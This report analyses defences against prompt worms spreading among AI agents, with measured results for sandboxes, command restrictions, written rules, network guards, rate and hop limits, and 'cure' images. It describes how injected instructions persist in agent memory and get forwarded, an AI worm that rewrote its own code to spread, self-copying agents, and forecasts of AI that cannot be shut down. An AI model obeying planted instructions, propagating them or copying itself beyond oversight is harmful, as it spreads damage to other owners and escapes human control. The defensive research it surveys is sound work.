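The most effective defence that researchers have tested against a prompt worm is a setting already included in OpenClaw, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. It stopped the worm in every trial, but when the same researchers searched published settings files, they found no owner using it. In an open network, no operator can turn on such a measure for everyone, so each defence depends on someone who can act and has a reason to.

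### Protecting the agent

The easiest measure is to tell the agent to be careful. *AgentWorm* tested three sets of written rules that OpenClaw users had shared with each other. On four models, general advice to be cautious lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside text as data, never as instructions, made no clear further difference (53%). The strictest set, which also told the agent never to change its own settings at a stranger's request, lowered the rate to 37%. At that rate, an infected agent that contacted five others per cycle, as in the paper's projection, would still infect almost two of them on average.

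Written rules are weak partly because they sit in the same files as the injected instructions, and the model tends to give both the same authority. Developers can try to separate instructions from data more firmly by training the model or by marking which text came from outside. Newer hosted models resist injections much better, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites tests in which attackers defeated 12 published defences by adapting to each one, most of them more than 90% of the time.

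Controls outside the model don't depend on its judgement. *AgentWorm* tested two that OpenClaw provides. One restricts the commands an agent may run, which is a form of least privilege (giving a program only the powers it needs). The other is a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards changes when the session ends.

| Control | Agent saved the instruction | Carried out the harmful task | Passed the instruction on |
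|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the harm but hardly affected the spread, so infected agents became the symptomless carriers described earlier. The sandbox worked because the instruction never reached the agent's permanent files. It may be less effective against a worm that spreads between agents within a single session, since Zha and Wang found that an agent without permission to write files could still forward an instruction.

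The University of Toronto team that built the AI-driven worm followed a similar principle to keep it inside the laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that the agent several times rewrote its own code after failing to spread. The researchers therefore did not rely on any safeguard inside its virtual machine, and enforced every limit from the host computer, which the agent could not reach.

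OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on. *AgentWorm* examined settings files published on GitHub by 27 April 2026. Fifty came from real use, and none of them enabled the sandbox or restricted commands, although 31 controlled who could connect to the agent. People who publish their settings may be unusually careless. Even if the files were a random sample, finding no sandbox in 50 files would be consistent with as many as 7% of owners using it. The paper recommends that OpenClaw's developers turn the sandbox on by default. The network would remain almost as open, because anyone could still join, but some agents could no longer install tools and improve their own files.

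Asking owners to approve each installation or forwarded message gives them a chance to notice something odd, but it takes time. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before switching to a weaker setting. Approval is most practical for rare, consequential steps, such as installing a skill. *AgentWorm*'s instruction travelled through routine replies, where approval is least practical.

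### Breaking the link between reading and acting

Zha and Wang designed a defence that assumes the model will sometimes be fooled. They observe that a persistent worm needs three events in order: the agent saves hostile text, later reads it back, and then does something risky, such as sending a message or running code. Their software interrupts this sequence in different places for different kinds of file:

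- The agent cannot change its core instructions while it is running. Only a signed update from an administrator can.
- Notes that derive from outside text go into a separate store. The software moves a note into trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source, purpose and expiry date. The model can propose a note but not approve it.
- The agent cannot read back a file containing outside text while it has the power to take risky actions.
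- After reading a stranger's message or web page, the agent can still summarise and analyse it, but needs approval for risky actions until its context has been reset or an outside check has cleared the material.

In tests on one of the three frameworks, this defence blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated. They also prove that no persistent worm can complete the sequence if the software controls every relevant read and action and never loses track of which text came from outside. The proof does not show how often real software would meet those conditions. The paper does not report the number of trials for the defence or measure how much it slows an agent down.

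The researchers report that legitimate work continued as normal, but an open network would be a much harder test. In the bus timetable example from the opening section, the cycling club's agent reads a forum and forwards a skill to a hotel. Under these rules it would have to ask its owner before forwarding the skill, because it has just read text from strangers. Most useful exchanges between strangers' agents likewise involve reading text from strangers and then sending something on. Framework developers would have to build the defence, and owners would have to accept agents that act less automatically.

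Resetting an agent's memory removes a saved instruction but leaves the agent just as easy to infect again. The owner also loses useful notes unless they have kept a clean copy. Someone outside the agent has to decide when to reset it.

### Checking packages

A digital signature on a skill proves which key approved it and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record can show where its parts came from. Neither shows that the skill is safe. The Shai-Hulud worm published infected packages through the accounts of trusted maintainers, and signatures would have helped only if the signing keys were out of the worm's reach. Signatures are still useful after an attack because they identify affected copies and prevent others from publishing under the same name.

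Declared permissions limit what a skill can do after installation. The timetable skill needs one website and a calendar, so the harness could refuse it access to passwords or messages. *AgentWorm* recommends declared permissions, publisher signatures and a mandatory review of skills on ClawHub, but did not test any of them. The harness has to enforce the limits, because a list of permissions that the agent merely reads is only another written rule.

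Scanning skills helps against known attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence that a new skill is safe. Hermes Agent's scanner blocked all the *AgentWorm* skills until the researchers adapted them. Even then, the attack succeeded less often on Hermes than on OpenClaw, partly because Hermes opens a skill's full instructions only when a task requires them.

A marketplace could also require independent certificates. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn that the companies issuing them may do the job badly. TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one analysis found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

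A harness could check installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones and disable any that appear on it. Whoever maintained the list could then disable any skill on those machines, including one they merely disliked. Owners could reduce that risk by choosing among several lists, though some would then get warnings later than others.

### Guarding a whole group

Software that monitors every message in a group can look for patterns that no single agent would notice. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard to distinguish between attackers, agents that an attacker has infected, and healthy agents. It checks how each agent's messages change over time and whether the agent's neighbours look suspicious. If an agent appears infected but has no suspicious neighbours, it is probably a false alarm, because the infection would have to come from a neighbour. The guard replaces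 attackers with copies of a healthy agent and removes harmful content from infected agents' replies.

A guard worked better when it treated the infected agents as well as the original attackers. When it treated only the attackers, attack success after three rounds was 30% higher in a test involving tools and 11% higher in one involving memory.

The researchers compared INFA-Guard with several earlier guards, including AgentSafe and G-Safeguard. The table gives the average attack success rate across five tests after three rounds of messages.

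| Guard | Agents running GPT-4o-mini | Agents running Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| AgentSafe | 32% | 40% |
| G-Safeguard | 17% | 15% |
| INFA-Guard | 11% | 10% |

Some guards made particular attacks more likely to succeed. On a set of school maths problems, misleading prompts succeeded 18% of the time against unguarded GPT-4o-mini agents and 31% of the time against those guarded by AgentSafe. A guard that works for one model or task may therefore fail on another.

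INFA-Guard needs someone who can read all the messages and replace any agent. A company can do that with its own agents. Moltbook's owner could read posts and suspend accounts, but could not replace the software on members' computers. In a network without an operator, nobody has either power, and giving someone both would mean accepting a central authority with access to everyone's conversations.

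### Limiting contacts and copies

Rate limits don't require interpreting what a message means. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson noticed that an infected computer tries to contact many new machines in a short time, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has used recently. His "virus throttle" slows only connections to new machines.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that let a computer contact its five most recent partners freely. Connections to anyone else waited in a queue, which released one destination per second. If 100 connection attempts were waiting, the throttle blocked all further ones, because a queue that long suggested a worm. It stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second and the faster Slammer in 0.02 seconds. Ordinary users noticed no difference in early trials, because delays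 to legitimate connections were usually too short to matter.

The throttle was much less effective when only some computers had it. Without throttles, the Nimda worm took just over 20 minutes to infect all 16 test machines, and it was no slower when a quarter or half of them had throttles. With three-quarters equipped, it reached about half the machines in that time, and with all of them equipped it did not spread at all. Partial use still reduced congestion, as equipping half the machines cut the worm's traffic by more than half. A throttle protects other people from its owner's computer, so an individual owner gains little by installing one.

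Williamson's later paper, *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle*, applied the same idea to email. A similar limit would catch an agent that suddenly floods a forum, but it would rarely catch an infected agent that includes the instruction in replies it would have sent anyway. A limit per account also gives someone with 1,000 accounts 1,000 allowances, so it works better where fake identities are hard to create.

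Limiting the number of contacts can help even when messages travel slowly. In the model behind *AgentWorm*'s projection, an outbreak ends if the share of infected agents that owners clean in each cycle exceeds

1 − 1 / (1 + kp)

where k is the number of agents that each infected agent contacts per cycle and p is the chance that each one accepts. With five contacts and the average acceptance rate of 63%, owners would have to clean 76% of infected agents every cycle. With one contact, 39% would be enough. Neither rate is plausible if a cycle lasts half an hour and owners clean their agents by hand, but a limit on contacts makes automatic cleaning much more likely to succeed.

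A hop limit stops a message after agents have forwarded it a set number of times. If each affected agent affects two more, a limit of three hops holds the spread from one agent to 14 others on average (2 + 4 + 8). The messaging software has to keep the count, since agents often restate a message in their own words. The limit would also stop a useful warning after three hops.

Delaying forwarded messages doesn't change how many agents each case infects, but it gives people time to respond. If messages spread in half-hourly rounds, ten rounds take five hours. Holding each forwarded message for six hours would stretch that to about 65 hours. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) points out that tolerating a larger outbreak gives defenders little extra time, because the time available increases only with the logarithm of the outbreak's size, so an outbreak 1,000 times as large allows only about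 ten more doublings.

The same paper analyses agents that ask permission to copy themselves. If each agent makes b requests and a reviewer approves a share p of them, each agent creates b × p copies on average. The population stays contained only if p is below 1/b. For example, if each agent makes ten requests and the reviewer refuses 80% of them, each agent creates two copies on average, and the population has about an 84% chance of growing without limit. A reviewer who considers requests one at a time may therefore approve far too many while believing they are being strict.

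A fixed limit on the total number of copies, including copies of copies, avoids this problem. If the limit is 50, there can never be more than 50, however many the reviewer approves. Somebody outside the agents has to enforce the limit. A hosting or model company could do so for one customer, but an agent with accounts at several companies would have a separate limit at each.

Defenders can also concentrate on hubs, since protecting them reduced spread the most in the earlier calculations. On an agent network, hubs include popular accounts, directories and skill marketplaces. Checking what hubs forward would stop much of the spread without burdening everyone else, but it would give hub operators more control over what circulates. Reputation scores can help agents decide which strangers to trust if the scores are hard to fake, but they do not help when an infected agent has an honest past.

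Quarantine is harsher and easier to apply in an emergency. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", connections to a website or service that only agents use. If a worm spread, the service could suspend its agent channel while people continued to use the site. This would also stop harmless agents, and it would miss any agents that used the ordinary website. With the channel suspended, warnings to agents would have to be sent another way.

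### Cures that spread by themselves

If a harmful message can spread through a network without permission, a cure might spread the same way. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this against an infectious image of the kind used in the Agent Smith experiment. In the simulation, 128 agents chatted in pairs, each with an album of images to discuss. The harmful image spread because agents' search software ranked it above the others.

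Four of the agents, about 3%, had the defence. When one of them detected harmful output, it made a new image that the search software ranked even higher and that led to a harmless conversation. Ordinary agents then chose and shared this image, which acted as a cure. In the long run, the cure spreads more than the infection if a cured agent is more likely to convert an infected one than an infected agent is to convert a cured one.

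Without the cure, the harmful image affected about 99% of agents at once. With it, the peak was between 55% and 78%, depending on the attack, and by round 50 about 3% or less were still infected. Around 90% of agents caught the infection at some point despite the cure, but more than 95% of infected agents recovered. Using 16 defended agents lowered the peak to about 40%.

The cure had side effects. Agents tended to talk about the same one or two images and permanently lost some information from their albums. The experiment used a single simulated environment in which every agent ran the same model, so the cure worked equally well on all of them.

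A cure for a text-based prompt worm would face a harder problem because, like the worm, it would have to carry instructions for each agent to change its memory and pass the message on. Models that learn to refuse such instructions would also refuse the cure, and an agent that accepted it might accept a malicious imitation. An agent could instead fetch a signed correction from a source its owner had chosen in advance. The correction would spread more slowly, but owners would have agreed to it.

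The Welchia worm shows how a fix can do harm when nobody has agreed to it. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, Welchia began to enter computers through the same flaw, remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. According to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*, so many computers on the same network tried to download the patch at once that the traffic could bring the network down.

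Some of Welchia's victims had never had Blaster. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that antivirus software had kept Blaster out of the US Navy and Marine Corps network, but Welchia got in and brought web services on 50,000 of the network's computers nearly to a standstill. Welchia's author had no way to know that the Navy was already testing Microsoft's patch and preparing to install it that week. "We were erring on the side of caution," said Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network. Earlier patches had caused problems, so the Navy tested each one before using it.

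Welchia also disrupted computers at the US State Department. Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* notes that it could enter some web servers through a second flaw, unrelated to Blaster, the worm it was meant to remove. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), Weaver, who had helped analyse Code Red, wrote that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Welchia did not stop Blaster either, which was still infecting computers a year later.

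Cowpox avoids part of this danger because the agents exchange images as usual and nobody breaks into a computer. But its cure changes what strangers' agents do without asking their owners. Anyone who released such a cure on a real network could test it on only a few kinds of agent, and could not recall it if it caused trouble elsewhere.

### Cutting off resources from outside

Agents need computing power, a model, a network connection and often money, and any supplier of these can cut off an agent that depends on it. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting firms learn to recognise servers that frequently call language models, that model companies prepare to detect and block self-copying agents, and that payment services consider when to require stronger proof of identity. These checks would also affect harmless agents, since many ordinary web applications call a model too.

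How much the suppliers can do depends on what is spreading. The table compares a persona copy on a rented server, a prompt worm among ordinary users' agents, and an open-weight model that runs on devices it has broken into.

| Who acts | Persona copy on a rented server | Prompt worm among users' agents | Open-weight model on seized devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting firm | Can shut down the server | Can do little, as many agents run at home | Usually has no account to close |
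| Model company | Can close the account or block the copy | Can improve hosted models and block known attacks | Receives no requests it could refuse |
| Payment service | Can cut off cards and bank payments | Can limit theft but not the spread | Can do little, as victims pay for the power |
| Developer of the agent software | Can fix flaws, if the copy installs updates | Can turn on isolation by default | Has no control over the attacker's version |
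| Network operator | Can block the server's address | Can close a forum but rarely filter single messages | Can isolate infected devices and warn owners |
| Owner of the machine | Is the hosting firm | Can isolate and reset the agent | Can patch, disconnect or replace the device |

The persona copy has the most points of control. Turning off its server stops that copy, and closing a model account can stop several copies at once if they share the account. But a copy may go unnoticed, or it may switch to another model company or to an open-weight model on a machine rented anonymously with cryptocurrency. Suppliers would have to act early and together. They would also need an appeals process, because an owner like Alice, who asked her agent to make a copy, has done nothing wrong.

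The agents infected by a prompt worm belong to people who want to keep using them. A model company would do better to improve the model's resistance and tell these owners to reset their agents than to close their accounts, which would punish the victims. The operator of a forum or marketplace can remove an infected page or skill, but the instruction would still spread through private messages. Isolation by default looks most promising here, because one decision by a framework's developers could protect many owners who never change their settings.

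Most of these measures fail against the open-weight worm. According to the *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* project page, the worm never contacts a model company, so refusals, content filters and usage limits cannot affect it. A model's developer can act only before releasing the weights. The worm also doesn't install skills from a marketplace, ask an owner for approval, or need an account on an agent forum, so measures applied at those points don't stop it either.

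Defenders then have to rely on ordinary computer security. Patching would have to be much faster than it was after Code Red, because the prototype could exploit newly published flaws within hours. Dividing a network into sections with strict controls between them limits how far an intruder can move from any one machine. The test network had no such divisions, and the researchers expect even basic ones would have greatly reduced the worm's reach, though they did not test this.

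The worm took about five days to reach half the test network, which gives defenders some time, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could detect. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so a real attacker's version might be harder to find. Defenders could probably slow it most by cleaning the machines that ran its model before the others, much as they would protect hubs first.

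Companies can do all this on their own networks, but nobody does it for neglected household devices such as the cheap TV boxes described earlier. Internet providers could warn the owner or disconnect the device, but the owner may not know how to repair it. A botnet-style takedown might not help either, since a worm that plans its own attacks doesn't need regular commands.

### Identifying agents and reporting incidents

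When an unfamiliar agent causes trouble, its victims may not know who owns it or whom to tell. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running agent a unique identifier, which can carry information such as the agent's certificates and could link the agent to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it only under agreed conditions, such as a court case.

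Identifiers would help contain a spread. If an agent created others to share a harmful task, their identifiers could link them to the original. Different websites could recognise the same agent causing problems on each of them, and block it without blocking every other agent on the same model. Tracing and blocking would work on a persona copy as long as the hosting firm required identifiers. A prompt worm's victims would have valid identifiers, which would help people warn the victims' owners, but an open-weight worm would not carry one.

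An identifier system also creates risks. Attackers could steal codes, or use leaked activity records to find valuable targets. Requiring a link to a real identity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas, so Chan and colleagues do not think it suits every use of agents. The link also would not prevent misconduct by someone who expects no legal consequences.

Incident reports matter most for agents that run on their owners' machines, because no company can observe them there, and the other agents and people who deal with them may be the only witnesses. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents reasoned that they had no way to alert a human. A standard reporting channel would remove that obstacle. It would also attract false reports, and an attacker could flood it with them to distract investigators. Whoever ran the channel would need a way to filter out false reports,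 and either the authority to act on the true ones or the cooperation of those who could.

Some damage can be undone once somebody has reported it. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could reverse an infected agent's payments and messaging services could withdraw its messages. Reversals can't repair physical harm, and if they became too easy, owners and developers might take less care to prevent mistakes. Sellers might also hesitate to deal with agents whose purchases could later be cancelled.

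Existing legal duties cover only parts of the problem. The Morris case established that a person who releases a worm can be prosecuted, but prosecution does little to stop the copies. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues think identifiers could help providers meet this duty, but the article doesn't require agents to identify themselves to each other.

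The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to hijacked devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. That duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and the main requirements for secure design and updates follow in December 2027. The law covers products sold in the EU, so it should eventually reduce the supply of neglected TV boxes and routers there. It does not cover free software developed outside commercial activity, which may exclude many small agent projects.

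Technical standards are mostly voluntary. Agent2Agent and ERC-8004 give agents common ways to describe themselves, but developers can ignore both. The World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, hosts a discussion group on agents, but such groups cannot force anyone to comply. Large platforms may have more influence because they can refuse agents that do not follow a standard.

A weak standard can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the system that internet networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide, because other networks accepted its false directions. Engineers have since developed a way to verify such directions, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Agent networks could have the same problem if they grow around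 a protocol that cannot verify who sent a message or withdraw a harmful one.

### The case for keeping networks open

Many of these measures would be easier to apply if one operator approved every agent, but that operator would also be a single point of failure, as Moltbook's exposed database showed. On a network with many independent relays, a similar mistake at one relay would affect fewer members, and the other relays could still carry warnings.

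An operator that can block a harmful agent can also block a competitor or a critic. Chan and colleagues warn that large companies might refuse to recognise identifiers from rival systems, much as a restaurant cannot move its reviews from Yelp to Google. A government could pressure the operator to remove agents that publish unwelcome information. Open entry protects people with good reasons to avoid corporate and government control, but it protects spammers and fraudsters equally well.

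Openness also lets outsiders find weaknesses. *AgentWorm* could test OpenClaw and check how people configured it because the code and many settings files were public. Zha and Wang's method for finding places where hostile text can persist needs either the source code or detailed records of how the software runs. By contrast, the independent investigators of the Hugging Face incident depended on OpenAI for access to its agents' records. Attackers can study public code too, and a published weakness remains dangerous until owners act on it. The 50 settings files without a sandbox suggest that many owners would not act.

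A network can admit any agent and still restrict what that agent can do if each member isolates its own tools, limits messages from strangers and asks its owner before installing a skill. These precautions don't require a central authority. But they protect the network only if most members adopt them, and in a fully open network nobody can force the rest to do so or clean up the agents already infected.

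## How likely and how costly is a large outbreak?

Worms that destroy data have been rare, but two since 2009 have each cost at least $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate that AI could add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage if it let many more people build such worms. No comparable estimate appears to exist for instructions that spread between agents, or for agents that copy themselves.

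### Three possible outcomes

An outbreak could become a lasting nuisance, like spam. It could do enormous damage within days, as NotPetya did in 2017. Or it could leave behind a population of agents that nobody can remove. How long an outbreak lasts is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Conficker, for example, stayed on millions of computers for more than a year after defenders had restricted its operators.

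*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts a nuisance on the scale of computer viruses. The best argument for this view comes from a reader's comment on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay about agents that earn their own running costs. The reader points out that such an agent would compete with companies that buy computing power and electricity more cheaply. Any of those companies could start a new AI worker for less than the agent needs to keep running.

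Suppose an agent earns $22 a day and spends $20 on computing. If starting a copy costs $40, the agent can afford one every 20 days. If competition from other agents then cuts its earnings by 10%, to $19.80, it can no longer cover its computing costs. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a growing population of agents could eliminate the profits it depends on. Agents that steal computing power or defraud people would avoid part of this problem. The same reader doubts that such agents would do well, because criminal cartels and intelligence agencies could also run similar agents more cheaply.

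The case for a costly outbreak rests on how much worse the 2017 worms could have been. NotPetya nearly wiped all of the shipping company Maersk's data. One backup server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have caused about $100 billion of damage. Security has improved since, and Microsoft reported no known WannaCry infections on Windows 10, so a worm would now have to be more sophisticated to do as much damage.

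Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, believes we are rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Zhou and Freeman warn only that small models spreading across household devices would be hard to shut down. Anthropic, where they work, recommends making devices more secure against such models but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

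*The Agentic Clusterfuck* gives about a 35% chance that something like its scenario happens within a few years. In that scenario, an open-source agent becomes good enough to make a modest profit, so people start huge numbers of them. Shutting down one server would achieve little, because the agents could keep backups wherever they found computing power, including in countries that refuse to help. Owners would release the agents deliberately, so none would need to escape, and owners could keep replacing any that defenders removed. That makes the scenario more plausible than one about a single rogue system, but it also means the outcome depends on whether the agents stay profitable.

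There is stronger evidence that an outbreak could persist than that it would be permanent. Ladish's warning concerns an AI that steals its own weights, whereas the agents in Palisade's tests installed open-weight models on machines chosen because they were vulnerable. Anthropic expects replicators to be slow and to rely on poorly protected devices. Such a population could last for years on neglected hardware and still cost less than NotPetya did in a few days.

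### The GovAI model

Watkins, a sceptic quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks human attackers using AI are a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet. Halstead and Righetti focus on such attackers in their report, examining how much AI would increase the economic damage from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of computers.

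Their answer centres on what they call elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite exploit has four features:

- It works without the victim clicking or opening anything.
- It lets an attacker run code on the victim's computer from elsewhere.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers.
- It works against software on more than 10 million systems.

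Halstead and Righetti argue that building such an exploit is much harder than any other step in making a destructive worm. Their best evidence is from 2017, when attackers used leaked US National Security Agency tools in both WannaCry and NotPetya within two months of the leak.

The report sorts possible attackers into five levels, from about a million hobbyists to about five leading states. Its main scenario concerns the second level, an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers who can spend several weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation. In the scenario, access to AI lets a quarter of them build elite exploits after three months of full-time work, which would give 2,500 to 25,000 people that ability. The higher levels contain perhaps 100 to 1,000 criminal groups and a few dozen states, not all of which can build such exploits now.

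To estimate the risk, the model combines three quantities:

expected damage ≈ chance that somebody is both able and willing to attack × damage from the attack

A simplified example shows how much the risk depends on people's willingness to attack. If 10,000 people could build a destructive worm and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 10%. With average damage of $20 billion, the expected cost would be about $2 billion a year. If each person's chance were 1 in 10,000, the chance of an attack would rise to 63% and the expected cost to nearly $13 billion. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so honest estimates of them can differ by a factor of ten.

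Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Each survey wave had 17 to 21 respondents. The model then drew repeatedly from the ranges they gave, with damage set between $1 billion and $150 billion. It counts only the first major attack in a year.

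The model implies that the AI scenario would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage. Within each group, the top of the 90% confidence interval for expected damage is ten to a hundred times the bottom. The groups mostly agreed on the overall size of the risk but disagreed about its source, particularly how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Different mistakes may have cancelled out, so the agreement on overall risk is less reassuring than it seems.

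The table gives the median answers to the survey's direct questions about the risk. The first two baseline percentages are calculated from the increases stated in the report.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, without further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, in the AI scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms in 2026, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
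| The same, in the AI scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Past attacks provide a check on the baseline. Two attacks between 2009 and 2025 cost at least $1 billion each, which suggests a chance of about 13% a year, or an even chance of at least one within five years. Only NotPetya reached $10 billion, so the rate for attacks of that size is about 6% a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 5% is close to that rate, and the experts' estimate is twice as high. Either could be right, because the historical rate is based on so few attacks.

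The totals of $10 billion and $15 billion do not match past losses well. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion over 17 years, or less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call the survey's baseline totals implausible and give more weight to the other methods. The mismatch may be partly because very unlikely disasters are hard to judge. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that damage would fall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such a disaster cost $3 trillion, that 0.1% chance would add $3 billion to the expected total.

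The relative increases are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. Respondents who overestimated the baseline may also have overestimated the AI scenario, and dividing one figure by the other would partly cancel the error. The direct answers suggest that the AI scenario would multiply the risk by about three to five.

### Safeguards and a four-month head start

All these estimates assume that developers release the capable model as open weights with no safeguards. The survey compared this policy with two others. Under the first, developers keep the model on their own servers and train it to refuse requests for exploits. Under the second, they do this for four months and then release the weights. During those four months, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers use an unrestricted version to find flaws.

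The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would lower the chance of a $10 billion worm. Some respondents expected only a small effect, and respondents disagreed so much that Halstead and Righetti do not recommend one policy over the other.

Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers. More capable ones could get around them, or steal a model's weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others. Refusals also hinder honest security researchers, whose requests can look just like an attacker's.

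Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders have to protect a lot of software and may find more flaws than they can fix. Some added that the eventual release would still give attackers permanent use of the model.

How much four months would help depends partly on how quickly patches are installed. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of installations of widely used software now receive a patch within two weeks to three months. If defenders fixed a flaw in the first month, most users would probably be safe by the time of the release, but many would still be exposed if the fix came in the fourth. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model built demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available.

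Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a new capability to raise the risk for between two weeks and three months. The longer-term effect is less clear. Developers can use the same AI to repair software before they release it, and they may begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. Devices that rarely receive new versions, such as cheap TV boxes, benefit little from this.

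Competition may limit both policies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap persists, keeping a model closed for good would give defenders only a few months before another developer's open model matched its hacking ability, which is little more than the planned head start would achieve. But AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

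### What has changed since the survey

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey between July 2025 and January 2026. The report's summary gives 2031 as the year the median expert expected AI to reach the elite exploit threshold and 2029 for the median superforecaster, but a later section gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative, because models were still poor at building exploits when the respondents answered.

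Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser show how quickly that changed. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for known flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, did so 181 times for the same flaws. It also built an exploit that took full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user. FreeBSD is not used widely enough to meet the report's fourth criterion, and no exploit Anthropic had described met all four.

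Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has met their threshold, because no unrestricted version of Mythos was public when they wrote. They also note that Anthropic's results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, while the scenario they consider involves moderately skilled individuals. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would meet the threshold.

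Other measures support this. AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which implies nearly a threefold increase in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies almost a sixfold increase in a year. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster trend.

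In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. The network had stronger protection than the one Mythos Preview beat in April, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

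AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also differed from the GovAI threshold, because taking over one company's network does not require an exploit that works on 10 million systems, and AISI did not ask the models to spread beyond that network. For the GovAI model, price matters more than speed. At $50 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could afford 200 attempts, if they could obtain an unrestricted model.

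A test on real products suggests that AI models still can't do the hardest work. The security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%, but neither solved any in the top category. Irregular calls that category "Elite", a term Halstead and Righetti also use but define separately.

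Actual attacks have changed less than these tests might suggest. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly but were not novel, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. This is the best current evidence for expecting an outbreak to be a nuisance, because it describes what attackers have done outside the laboratory. It does not rule out a costly worm, which would be one unusual attack among many ordinary ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the AISI results were published.

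Both findings can be true if attackers still mostly lack access to the most capable models. If so, the centre's reassurance could become outdated once an unrestricted model of similar ability is public.

### When might a language-model worm appear?

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that a worm driven by a language model has spread in the wild, but several people have predicted when such a worm, or the abilities it would need, will appear.

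| Forecast | Source | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying persona agents appear | A reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* | 50% by the end of 2026 |
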